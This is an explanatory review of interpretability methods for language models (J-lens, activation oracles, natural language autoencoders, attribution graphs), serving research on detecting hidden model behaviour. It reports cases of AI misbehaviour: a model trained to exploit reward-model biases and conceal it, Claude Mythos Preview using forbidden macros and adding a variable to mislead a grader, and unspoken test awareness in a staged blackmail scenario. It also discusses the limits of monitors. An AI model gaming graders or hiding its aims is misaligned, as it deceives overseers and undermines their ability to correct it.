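A set of 25 vectors can include several related concepts, so it does not amount to 25 separate thoughts. After a model had read only "shark" from a list of words, the readout already contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When a list's words were unrelated, only about six of the words read so far were present at once across the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer.

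The paper's title refers to a theory of how people can report and reason with a small part of what their brains process. Gurnee and colleagues see functional parallels between the J-space and what this theory describes, but they take no position on whether language models experience anything.

### Swapping an unspoken step

To test whether a model uses what the lens shows, the researchers swap two concepts inside an activation. They calculate how much of each concept's J-lens vector the activation contains, swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, the activation (0, 1) contains 1.25 times the France vector and none of the chess vector. The swap turns this into (1, 0), which the later layers treat as chess.

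For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens readout included "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider concept with ant changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps made the intended answer the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Whether a swap succeeds depends heavily on the kind of concept. In the set of trials that included the earlier France–China swap, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 number-word swaps did. Swaps tended to fail when the activation only weakly matched the original concept. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't line up with the number tokens.

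Another swap changed the rhyme a model had planned. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens showed "fight" before the model began the second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the planned ending had influenced the words leading up to it.

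In arithmetic, the lens shows intermediate results in the order the calculation requires. Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and answered 49 without writing out any steps. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 were absent from the readout in roughly the first third of the layers, then rose together until they separated at about 71% of the depth. 21 reached the top of the readout first, 42 about eight percentage points of depth later, and 49 only in the final layers. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced activations at different layers with activations from other runs. Each number affected the answer at about the depth where the lens had shown it.

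These swaps don't show whether the J-space matters more than other parts of the activation that represent the same concept. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for intermediate concepts without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. They split each vector into its J-space component, which held roughly 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space component produced the intended answer in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. The figure for the remainder fell to 6% when they also stopped later layers from writing the concept back into the J-space.

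The imbalance was greater when the model had to name a concept it had chosen silently, such as a sport. Here the J-space component held a median of only 6–7% of the variance of the concept's vector. Swapping this component put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest of the vector did so in only 5%. The model therefore relies mostly on this small component to report a concept. However, the J-lens covers very little of how a model represents a concept, and other computations may depend on the rest.

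### What survives without the J-space

The researchers next suppressed the J-space as a whole by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to say. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, overstates this by describing it as deleting the J-space "entirely".

Even with the widest band of layers, Sonnet 4.5 was about as good as before at answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment and grammaticality, and finding answers in a passage. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. It was much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets. Its performance on mathematical word problems fell much less when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly, presumably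 because the text could hold the intermediate results.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the abilities that survive as automatic and those that fail as flexible. Both kinds can use the same information, such as the character count that a model uses to break lines at a fixed width. When the researchers replaced every count in the forties with one in the sixties within the J-space, the model still broke its lines in the right place. But when they asked the model for the length of a line, the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

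The researchers say they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will use the J-space. Suppressing it badly hurt performance on open-ended trivia questions, for example, but not on multiple-choice questions, many of which also test factual recall. This matters for anyone who hopes to monitor a model by reading its J-space, because a bad habit that training has reinforced often enough might become automatic and never appear there.

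### Gaps in the readout

The J-lens can identify only concepts that are single tokens. "Blackmail" appears as the fragment "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". The readout is also an unordered list, so if it contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", it doesn't show how the three are related. At some positions the top tokens make no sense to the researchers, and they have not measured how often this happens.

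The researchers tried two ways around the Jacobian lens's single-token limit. The template lens covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude writes passages that lead up to it without using it. The researchers then compute a direction that separates the model's activations at the end of these passages from its activations before other words. When they used this lens to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in the model's activations, the model said the composer of *Swan Lake* was German. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the model's eventual answer instead of the intermediate step. The oracle lens produces whole phrases, such as "delete keys while iterating" for a bug in a program, but requires training two additional models. It is closely related to natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences.

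Readouts are also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to read what is there.

### Nanda's review

Nanda thinks there is overwhelming evidence that models keep some intermediate results in a shared "cognitive space", a kind of working memory, and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. The review's main evidence is the swaps, particularly those on rhymes and two-step questions, and the order of the arithmetic results. Nanda also highlights an experiment in which the model had to repeat or switch its last choice between A and B, depending on how that choice had turned out. Swapping the representations of "repeat" and "switch" at the full stop ending the prompt reversed the model's choice. Nanda sees no good reason for a model to represent such a decision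 there unless later steps use it.

But the swaps on two-step questions may have simpler explanations. In the champagne example, the model could add a general direction for Frenchness to a direction for capital cities and get Paris from the sum, without ever working out that the country is France. Or the vectors for France and Paris may be similar, so that swapping France for China partly swaps Paris for Beijing.

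In both cases, swapping the country and swapping the capital should work at about the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Sonnet 4.5 and found that swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. This is good evidence that the model computes the intermediate first and then uses it. The 17% is an average over the questions they tested, so the shortcut could still explain individual ones.

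The review expresses more caution about experiments where the model writes a long response after an intervention, including one that removed signs of evaluation awareness in a staged blackmail test. Suppressing a word's vector may do little more than stop the model from writing that word, and the word's absence then changes the rest of the response.

Nanda also distinguishes between finding a model's variables and finding its algorithms. The J-lens finds variables. It shows that a model has reached 21 and then 42, but not how it added 4 and 17 or doubled the result. Swaps show which of these representations matter, but they don't identify the circuit that computes them either.

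Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia found a possible partial exception in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model. Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in its readouts after ambiguous text such as puns and lines of verse. Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. The tokens may therefore stand for a procedure the model is running, but they could also be a sign of confusion, and the result is preliminary.

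Nanda expects the J-lens to be more useful in practice for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. In one safety test, Opus 4.5 ignored some fabricated search results without saying why. The J-lens readout for those results included "fake" and "injection", which suggests the model had taken them for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads. Nanda would not have thought of this explanation on first reading the transcript.

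In another case, researchers had trained a model to exploit biases in the scoring models used in training and to hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 J-lens tokens even on prompts like "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model or in the trained model's logit lens readouts. The signal may be unusually clear, because narrow training like this can leave a model representing the topic all the time.

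### Replications on open models

Nanda, Blank and Bhatia also repeated some of the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, with mixed results. The J-lens showed English intermediates when the model answered questions in other languages, and the correct spellings of misspelt words. Swapping a silently chosen item had a weak effect in the expected direction. The rhyme and arithmetic experiments failed, and they thought their own errors or the weaker model might be the reason.

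On two-step facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose representations are closely related. If so, the simpler explanation that Gurnee and colleagues ruled out for Claude may be right for many of the Qwen questions.

Results on smaller models conflict. An online guide called *The Jacobian lens* reports that on a small open model the J-lens beat the logit lens on all six sets of test prompts. On misspelt words, for example, it scored 0.781 against the logit lens's 0.432. But in *J-Lens*, a report of a failed replication on GPT-2, the logit lens won in all 11 layers tested. The J-lens often ranked the correct answer thousands of places down, and fitting it on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference. A poor rank for the final answer is unsurprising,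 since the J-lens predicts Claude's outputs badly too, but it also lost on the task where it should have had the advantage.

A comment on Nanda's review describes a stricter test of the J-lens as a detector. The commenter used a model trained to follow hints silently, so they knew which responses contained the hidden behaviour, and they set the criterion for success before running the test. The J-lens scored 0.746 on new data, compared with 0.690 for a simple method that weights words by how often they occur. The difference was smaller than the margin set in advance. On control inputs without the hidden behaviour, the lens scored 0.591, which the commenter calls chance level. However, the uncertainty range was 0.532 to 0.659, so the score would be slightly above chance if chance is 0.5. The test covers only one model and one behaviour, but it is a reason not to assume that a J-lens reveals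 more than a careful reading of the transcript.

The method at least takes little compute to try. Fitting a lens takes one backward pass per prompt for each dimension of the residual stream. A backward pass is the calculation that traces effects back through the network. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough to beat the other two lenses. Nanda's group used four prompts to fit a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, which took about an hour on eight GPUs. Reading an activation then takes only one matrix multiplication per layer, plus the usual output step.

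### Better readings of early layers

*R-lens* (2026) suggests that much of the J-lens's noise in early layers comes from how the J-lens is calculated. It traces effects back from the end of the network, and errors build up along the way. The R-lens changes this calculation at a few points without changing the model's own computation. For example, when the network multiplies two numbers, *a* and *b*, ordinary gradients credit each number with the whole product, so the total credit is 2*ab* when the output is only *ab*. The R-lens credits each number with half the product.

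In the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, but the J-lens didn't show it until layer 14. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested, but its advantage grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

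The researchers also removed the directions for intermediate concepts from the first half of the layers. On most models, removing the R-lens directions reduced accuracy on two-step questions much more than removing the J-lens or logit lens directions. So early layers do contain some concepts that the model could put into words and later uses. Most of these concepts reappear in later layers, where the J-lens can read them. The R-lens is therefore more useful for tracing when a concept arises than for detecting it.

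Ayonrinde and Lindsey (October 2026) described a further version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. The ordinary J-lens gives every position in its sample text equal weight, though some positions contribute mostly noise. The J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, the weights mainly discard groups that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens changes and filters out spurious tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report, as an early result, that it finds intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens. It uses a single matrix per layer followed by the model's own output step, so its output is still a list of tokens.

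## Translating activations into sentences

A sentence can show how concepts are related, which a list of tokens can't, so researchers have trained language models to describe another model's activations in ordinary English. These descriptions are much easier to read than lens readouts or SAE latents, but much harder to trust, because a language model can write a plausible sentence about almost anything.

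### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to answer questions about the original models' activations. To ask a question, a researcher writes a prompt such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" with a placeholder token in front of it. After the oracle's second layer, software adds the activation under study, *v*, to the oracle's own vector *h* at the placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

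*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

The remaining layers then process this vector along with the question.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some activations came from conversations in which a model had instructions about how to behave, such as to talk like a pirate, and the questions were about those instructions. Others came from texts with known labels, and the oracle answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the third kind, the oracle predicted up to 20 tokens just before or after the activations in the text.

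The researchers tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. Each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. An oracle that had not been trained on activations from such models named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On another test, where a model followed encoded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%.

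Oracles also usually give an answer even when they have little evidence, because Karvonen and colleagues did not train them to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that asking the same question ten times helps identify reliable answers. On the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Answers that at least eight of the ten attempts agreed on were right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases produced such agreement.

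A more basic problem is that this kind of training requires correct answers. Researchers have them when the answer follows from the text or from instructions they wrote. They don't have them for the questions they most want to ask, such as whether a model privately suspects it is being tested or why it ignored a search result, so an oracle has to generalise from the first kind of question to the second. The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. For example, an oracle asked whether a model takes the user for a Russian speaker may answer yes only because that sounds likely.

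### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that needs no questions or answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of it, called an explanation. The reconstructor approximates the activation from the explanation alone. It keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and a learned linear map turns its last vector into the reconstruction *ĥ*.

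Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE, where *h̄* is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

They first rescale all activations to length 1. In the earlier triangle of France, chess and rain, if each feature is active alone a third of the time, the average activation is zero, and always guessing it gives a squared error of 1. If the true activation is France, (1, 0), and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40. An NLA with this error on average would have an FVE of 0.6. In a real model, the activations usually have a component in common, which makes the average a better guess. If the average had length 0.6, guessing it would give an error of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, and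 an NLA with the same error of 0.40 would have an FVE of 0.38.

An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense because it hasn't been trained to read a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore gave the verbalizer and reconstructor a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 the beginnings of many texts and asked it to list the features a language model would use to predict what came next. They then trained the verbalizer to write these lists from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

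After the warm start, the verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes explanations, the reconstructor turns them into vectors, and training makes the explanations with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely. The reconstructor trains at the same time on the latest explanations, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to how it wrote at the start of this stage. The NLAs in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

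The loss does not reward the verbalizer for writing true explanations. If it wrote "chess" for every France activation and "France" for every chess activation, the reconstructor could learn to swap them back, and the loss would be as low as with the right words. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves more generally that relabelling the explanations consistently leaves every reconstruction score unchanged while changing what a reader takes them to mean. Any truth in the explanations must come from the warm start, the penalty and the language model's existing tendencies. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text even as their FVE rose.

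### Hidden codes and invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an NLA's explanations become more informative as it is trained, using five tasks where they knew what the activation should contain. Scores rose on all five for each of three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. For example, accuracy at classifying texts from the Opus 4.6 explanations rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all these tasks, so the results don't show that the explanations reveal anything the text doesn't.

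The researchers also checked whether the verbalizer was passing hidden codes to the reconstructor. If the choice or order of words carried hidden information, rewriting the explanation should destroy it. They paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only a little each time. This drop did not grow during training. Condensing an explanation to two or three sentences reduced the FVE much more, but that also removes legitimate content.

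Other NLAs have done worse on similar checks. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) trained small NLAs on artificial texts whose content was fully known, and all five standard runs developed false wording that the reconstructor relied on. Denamganaï took two NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models and had a reconstructor from a different NLA read their explanations. This worked as well as the original reconstructor for the Qwen NLA but less well for the Gemma one, which suggests that the Gemma pair had developed some private conventions.

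The more common failure is confabulation, in which the explanation includes details that are plainly false. Given a text about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA got the theme right but named a chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text didn't mention. Zhang and Turner (2026) report the same pattern in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, where this NLA's claims were accurate 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details.

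Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two partial signs that a claim in an explanation is true. True claims recur more often than false ones in the explanations of neighbouring tokens, and deleting them hurts the reconstruction more. The second sign is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true. In practice, the researchers look for recurring themes and check them by other means.

Further training doesn't reduce confabulation, as it should if true claims help reconstruction more. The rate stayed roughly flat in the Claude NLAs. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as FVE rose. In the four NLAs Anthropic released, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than three quarters of claims. This measure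 can somewhat overstate confabulation, since a correct report of an unspoken thought would also count as unsupported. But many of the errors are about plain facts, such as a person's name.

Zhang and Turner showed that a good FVE is weak evidence that an NLA's descriptions are true. They repeated the warm start on Qwen2.5-7B with descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, the resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of a normally trained one, but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. Its FVE was probably high because even the false descriptions nearly always quoted the last token correctly. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67.

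In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final phase of training in which another language model checked the explanations' claims against the text, rewarding true ones and penalising false ones. This substantially improved accuracy, but applying the same reward throughout training made the explanations vague and full of hedges. The check also works only for claims about the text, so claims about the model's own processing would become more accurate only if the training generalised to them.

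### Steering with an edited explanation

Researchers can also edit an explanation to change the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added a second line ending in "rabbit". The NLA explanation at the line break, before the model had begun the second line, already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that explanation. They then ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break.

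The model then tended to end the line with "mouse" or "house", but the steering worked only about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with one reconstructed from the edited explanation had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at a layer where earlier work had located the planning.

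Adding a "mouse" direction might only make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. The edit mentioned no particular answer, so it must have affected something that comes before the choice of number. The behaviour is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

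These experiments test the reconstructor more than the verbalizer. A reconstructor that has learned the difference between "mouse" and "rabbit" can supply a useful steering direction even if the verbalizer's statement that the model was planning to say "rabbit" was only a guess.

### Tracing faults in Claude

The best evidence for NLAs comes from faults whose causes the researchers could confirm afterwards. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" didn't seem to be the cause, because the NLA explanations referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne".

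The researchers then counted mentions of languages in the explanations for five such conversations, each with a different reply language. The explanations mentioned the reply language well before the model began to use it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This made the researchers suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

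In another case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another, supported this. It showed a feature for numbers ending in 91 that was active on the original problem and had more influence on the answer than the tool's result.

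The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch rather than planned to mislead the user. Their reading is reasonable, but it assumes that the verbalizer didn't miss an earlier plan.

NLAs also turned up reasoning about grading in Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros in a program, but it used one and added a variable to indicate that it hadn't. The explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, a purpose the model's output never mentioned.

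### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves better because it realises it is being tested. Researchers can count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but it may suspect one without writing so. In one transcript of a staged scenario, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer and voiced no suspicion, but the NLA explanation included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

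To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model judge whether the explanations for those tokens referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 explanations did. They sampled tokens partly because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes covering every token impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

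By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding. The figure was below 1% on real conversations from Claude's website. The method flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

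No one can check these percentages against the model's true beliefs, so the researchers tested whether the percentages changed as expected. Rewriting evaluation prompts to sound more like real requests lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations they tried. Measured awareness also rose when they steered the model towards a representation of being tested and fell when they steered it away, on all six evaluations they tried.

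The first result may have a simpler explanation. The verbalizer is a copy of Opus 4.6, so it may recover the gist of a prompt from the activation and recognise the benchmark on its own. More realistic prompts would make the benchmark harder for the verbalizer to recognise, too. The steering result is better evidence, because the prompts stayed the same, but it shows only that the verbalizer can detect a signal the researchers added. The measure also missed some awareness. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it suspected a test, perhaps because random sampling rarely hit the relevant passage. The researchers recommend using the measure to compare evaluations rather than to estimate how often a model believes it is being tested.

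### An automated audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help find a model's hidden aim. They used a model from an earlier auditing exercise, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by the reward models that score answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide why it did so.

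An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model and won if it discovered that the model had learned that its odd behaviours exploited known biases of reward models. According to Anthropic's summary, agents with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12–15% of the time. Agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs trained on the same generic text as the NLA did not reliably help, because they had latents for individual behaviours but not for the idea that connected them.

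A win rate of 12–15% is still low, and the setup favoured the NLA in some ways. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not reward models. An auditor investigating an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. NLAs also made no difference when agents could search only the pretraining data, since a search for "reward model" found the invented study almost immediately. But they helped when agents could search all the training data, because the agents then looked mostly in the later stages of training, where the study didn't appear.

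### The verbalizer's own guesses

The verbalizer in this audit started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had presumably learned about the Oxford study too. It might have recognised the chocolate in a recipe and added the rest from its own memory. That would weaken the claim that the explanation describes what was in the activation, though it may not matter much to an auditor, since the copy's memory came from the suspect model.

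*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) tested two earlier methods on models with 8 billion parameters. One trains a verbalizer on questions with known answers, as activation oracles do, and the other uses a copy of the model with no extra training. On questions such as which currency a country uses, the trained verbalizer for Llama 3.1 averaged 64%. The ordinary model scored the same when given only the text and the question. Good results on such questions therefore don't show that a verbalizer reads anything beyond the text.

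They then trained a model on facts about invented people with invented attributes, which the verbalizer could not have learned. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes. When they instead trained the verbalizer, and not the model under study, on the facts, the trained method gave "correct" answers 12–45% of the time, although the activations could not have contained them. Some of these answers were correct by chance, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the higher figures are hard to explain unless the verbalizer was drawing on its own training.

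These results don't carry over directly to newer methods. In a similar test on open models, Karvonen and colleagues' oracles named the attributes of invented people about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the rate was 35%. The oracles hadn't learned these facts, so they must have read at least some of them from the activations.

Li and colleagues did not test NLAs. In the Opus 4.6 cases, evidence that didn't come from the verbalizer strongly confirms two particular explanations. The faulty training data existed, and the attribution graph showed the same route to 491. Because these cases were selected, they can't show how often an NLA's suggestions are right.

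In a more systematic test, Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language, using 32 wordings. In almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the document itself. So the explanations brought out information that the model had represented but couldn't easily report. However, the much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the documents alone, so an NLA has less to add on these tests when the model is stronger.

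Natural language autoencoder (NLA) explanations are weakest when a reader needs to distinguish between similar accounts. Denamganaï gave a language model one true summary of a conversation and several false ones that differed in only one or two claims. He scored its ranking of the summaries on a scale where 0 meant it did no better than with shuffled evidence and 100% meant a perfect ranking. With NLA explanations as evidence, it scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92–100% with the transcript. Other readers of the same explanations could usually pick out which conversation they described. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective requires only this kind of identification, since text can identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

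A transcript is not enough to show why a model did something. Denamganaï tested whether NLA explanations could, using multiple-choice questions in which a hint sometimes caused the model's answer, which he could verify by removing the hint. A linear probe could tell from the activations whether the hint had mattered, but the NLA explanations never mentioned it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used a broader task, in which agents predicted whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing report that agents that could consult NLAs did no better than agents that had only the transcript. An auditor therefore can't rule out a cause just because the NLA explanations don't mention it.

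## Tracing a computation from input to output

The methods described so far show what a model represents at certain points, but not how it gets from one representation to the next. Even a complete list of the features active on the champagne prompt wouldn't show whether the France feature activated the Paris feature or champagne activated both separately. Swapping one concept for another can test such a link, but only if someone already suspects it, so a full explanation needs the whole circuit.

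### Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs

Researchers first built circuits from whole attention heads and MLPs, mostly in small models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for such circuits in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 attention heads per layer. They chose multiple-choice questions because smaller models couldn't answer them. A 7-billion-parameter version picked the right letter 26% of the time, about the rate of guessing, while the full model was right 68% of the time.

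The final vector is the sum of all components' outputs, so the researchers could calculate how much each component directly raised the right letter's score without a separate run for each. Just 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. They then ran the model on one question but replaced these 45 components' outputs with their outputs on another question. The model mostly gave the second question's letter.

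Some of the heads attended from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copied it. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that these heads picked out "the Nth item in a list". They compressed the vectors that determine where the heads attend, keeping only three dimensions, without hurting performance on ordinary questions. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the performance, measured by loss. When the labels were numbers, the model did badly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing.

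The techniques for locating important components worked at 70 billion parameters, but the explanation of what the components did was only partly right. The study also treated each MLP as a single unit and left out how the model identified the correct answer.

### Replacing the MLPs

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) points out that MLPs are hard to trace through because an interpretable feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. A transcoder avoids this problem. It has a large dictionary like an SAE's, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of rebuilding the activations it receives, so it can stand in for the MLP.

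Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version called a cross-layer transcoder. Each entry reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If *x* is the residual stream where entry *i* reads, its strength is

*fᵢ* = JumpReLU(*wᵢ* · *x*)

where JumpReLU is a ReLU that also sets small positive values to zero. The predicted MLP output at layer *m* is the sum of *fᵢvᵢ*⁽ᵐ⁾ over all entries from layer *m* or earlier, where *vᵢ*⁽ᵐ⁾ is the direction that entry *i* writes at layer *m*. Ameisen and colleagues call the entries features, although, like SAE latents, they may not match anything the model uses.

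Their largest transcoder for Claude Haiku 3.5 had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. A transcoder with 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model had an error of 11.5%.

Replacing all the MLPs in the small model with its transcoder produced a model whose most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Still, with a mismatch on half the prompts, the altered model can't be used to explain the original without corrections.

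### Building the graph

The researchers make these corrections separately for each prompt. They run the original model and record its activations. At every layer and position, they subtract the transcoder's prediction from the MLP's true output and add the difference back as a constant, called an error term. They also freeze the attention patterns, which are the weights each head gives to earlier positions, and the factors the model uses to rescale activations. These steps guarantee that the corrected version produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

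With these parts frozen, the effect of one feature on another's input is linear. An attribution graph has a node for each active feature, prompt token, error term and likely output, and the edge from a source *s* to a feature *t* has the value

*A*ₛₜ = *f*ₛ · *c*ₛₜ

Here *f*ₛ is the source's strength, and *c*ₛₜ is the combined weight of all direct routes from *s* to *t* through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the JumpReLU.

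Suppose a feature for saying "Austin" receives these inputs:

| Source | Strength × weight | Edge | Share of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2 × 0.6 | 1.2 | 40% |
| Say a capital | 3 × 0.3 | 0.9 | 30% |
| Dallas | 1 × 0.3 | 0.3 | 10% |
| Error terms | – | 0.6 | 20% |

Dallas may also affect the output indirectly, through Texas. If 80% of the input to Texas comes from Dallas, this route adds 0.8 × 40% = 32% to Dallas's direct share of 10%, for a total influence of 42%. The researchers add up the influence along all routes to the output, using absolute values so that positive and negative effects don't cancel.

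Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output and then the most important edges between them. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges, which can still be hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A person then labels the features and groups those with similar roles. For example, three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts can form one group if all that matters is that the word starts with D.

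The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which the researchers test by changing features in that model. Some of these tests are nearly bound to succeed. If A excites B and B excites C in the graph, suppressing A will almost automatically weaken B, because the edge between them was calculated from the same weights and attention patterns. It is more informative to check whether C and the model's output also change as predicted.

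### The capital of the state containing Dallas

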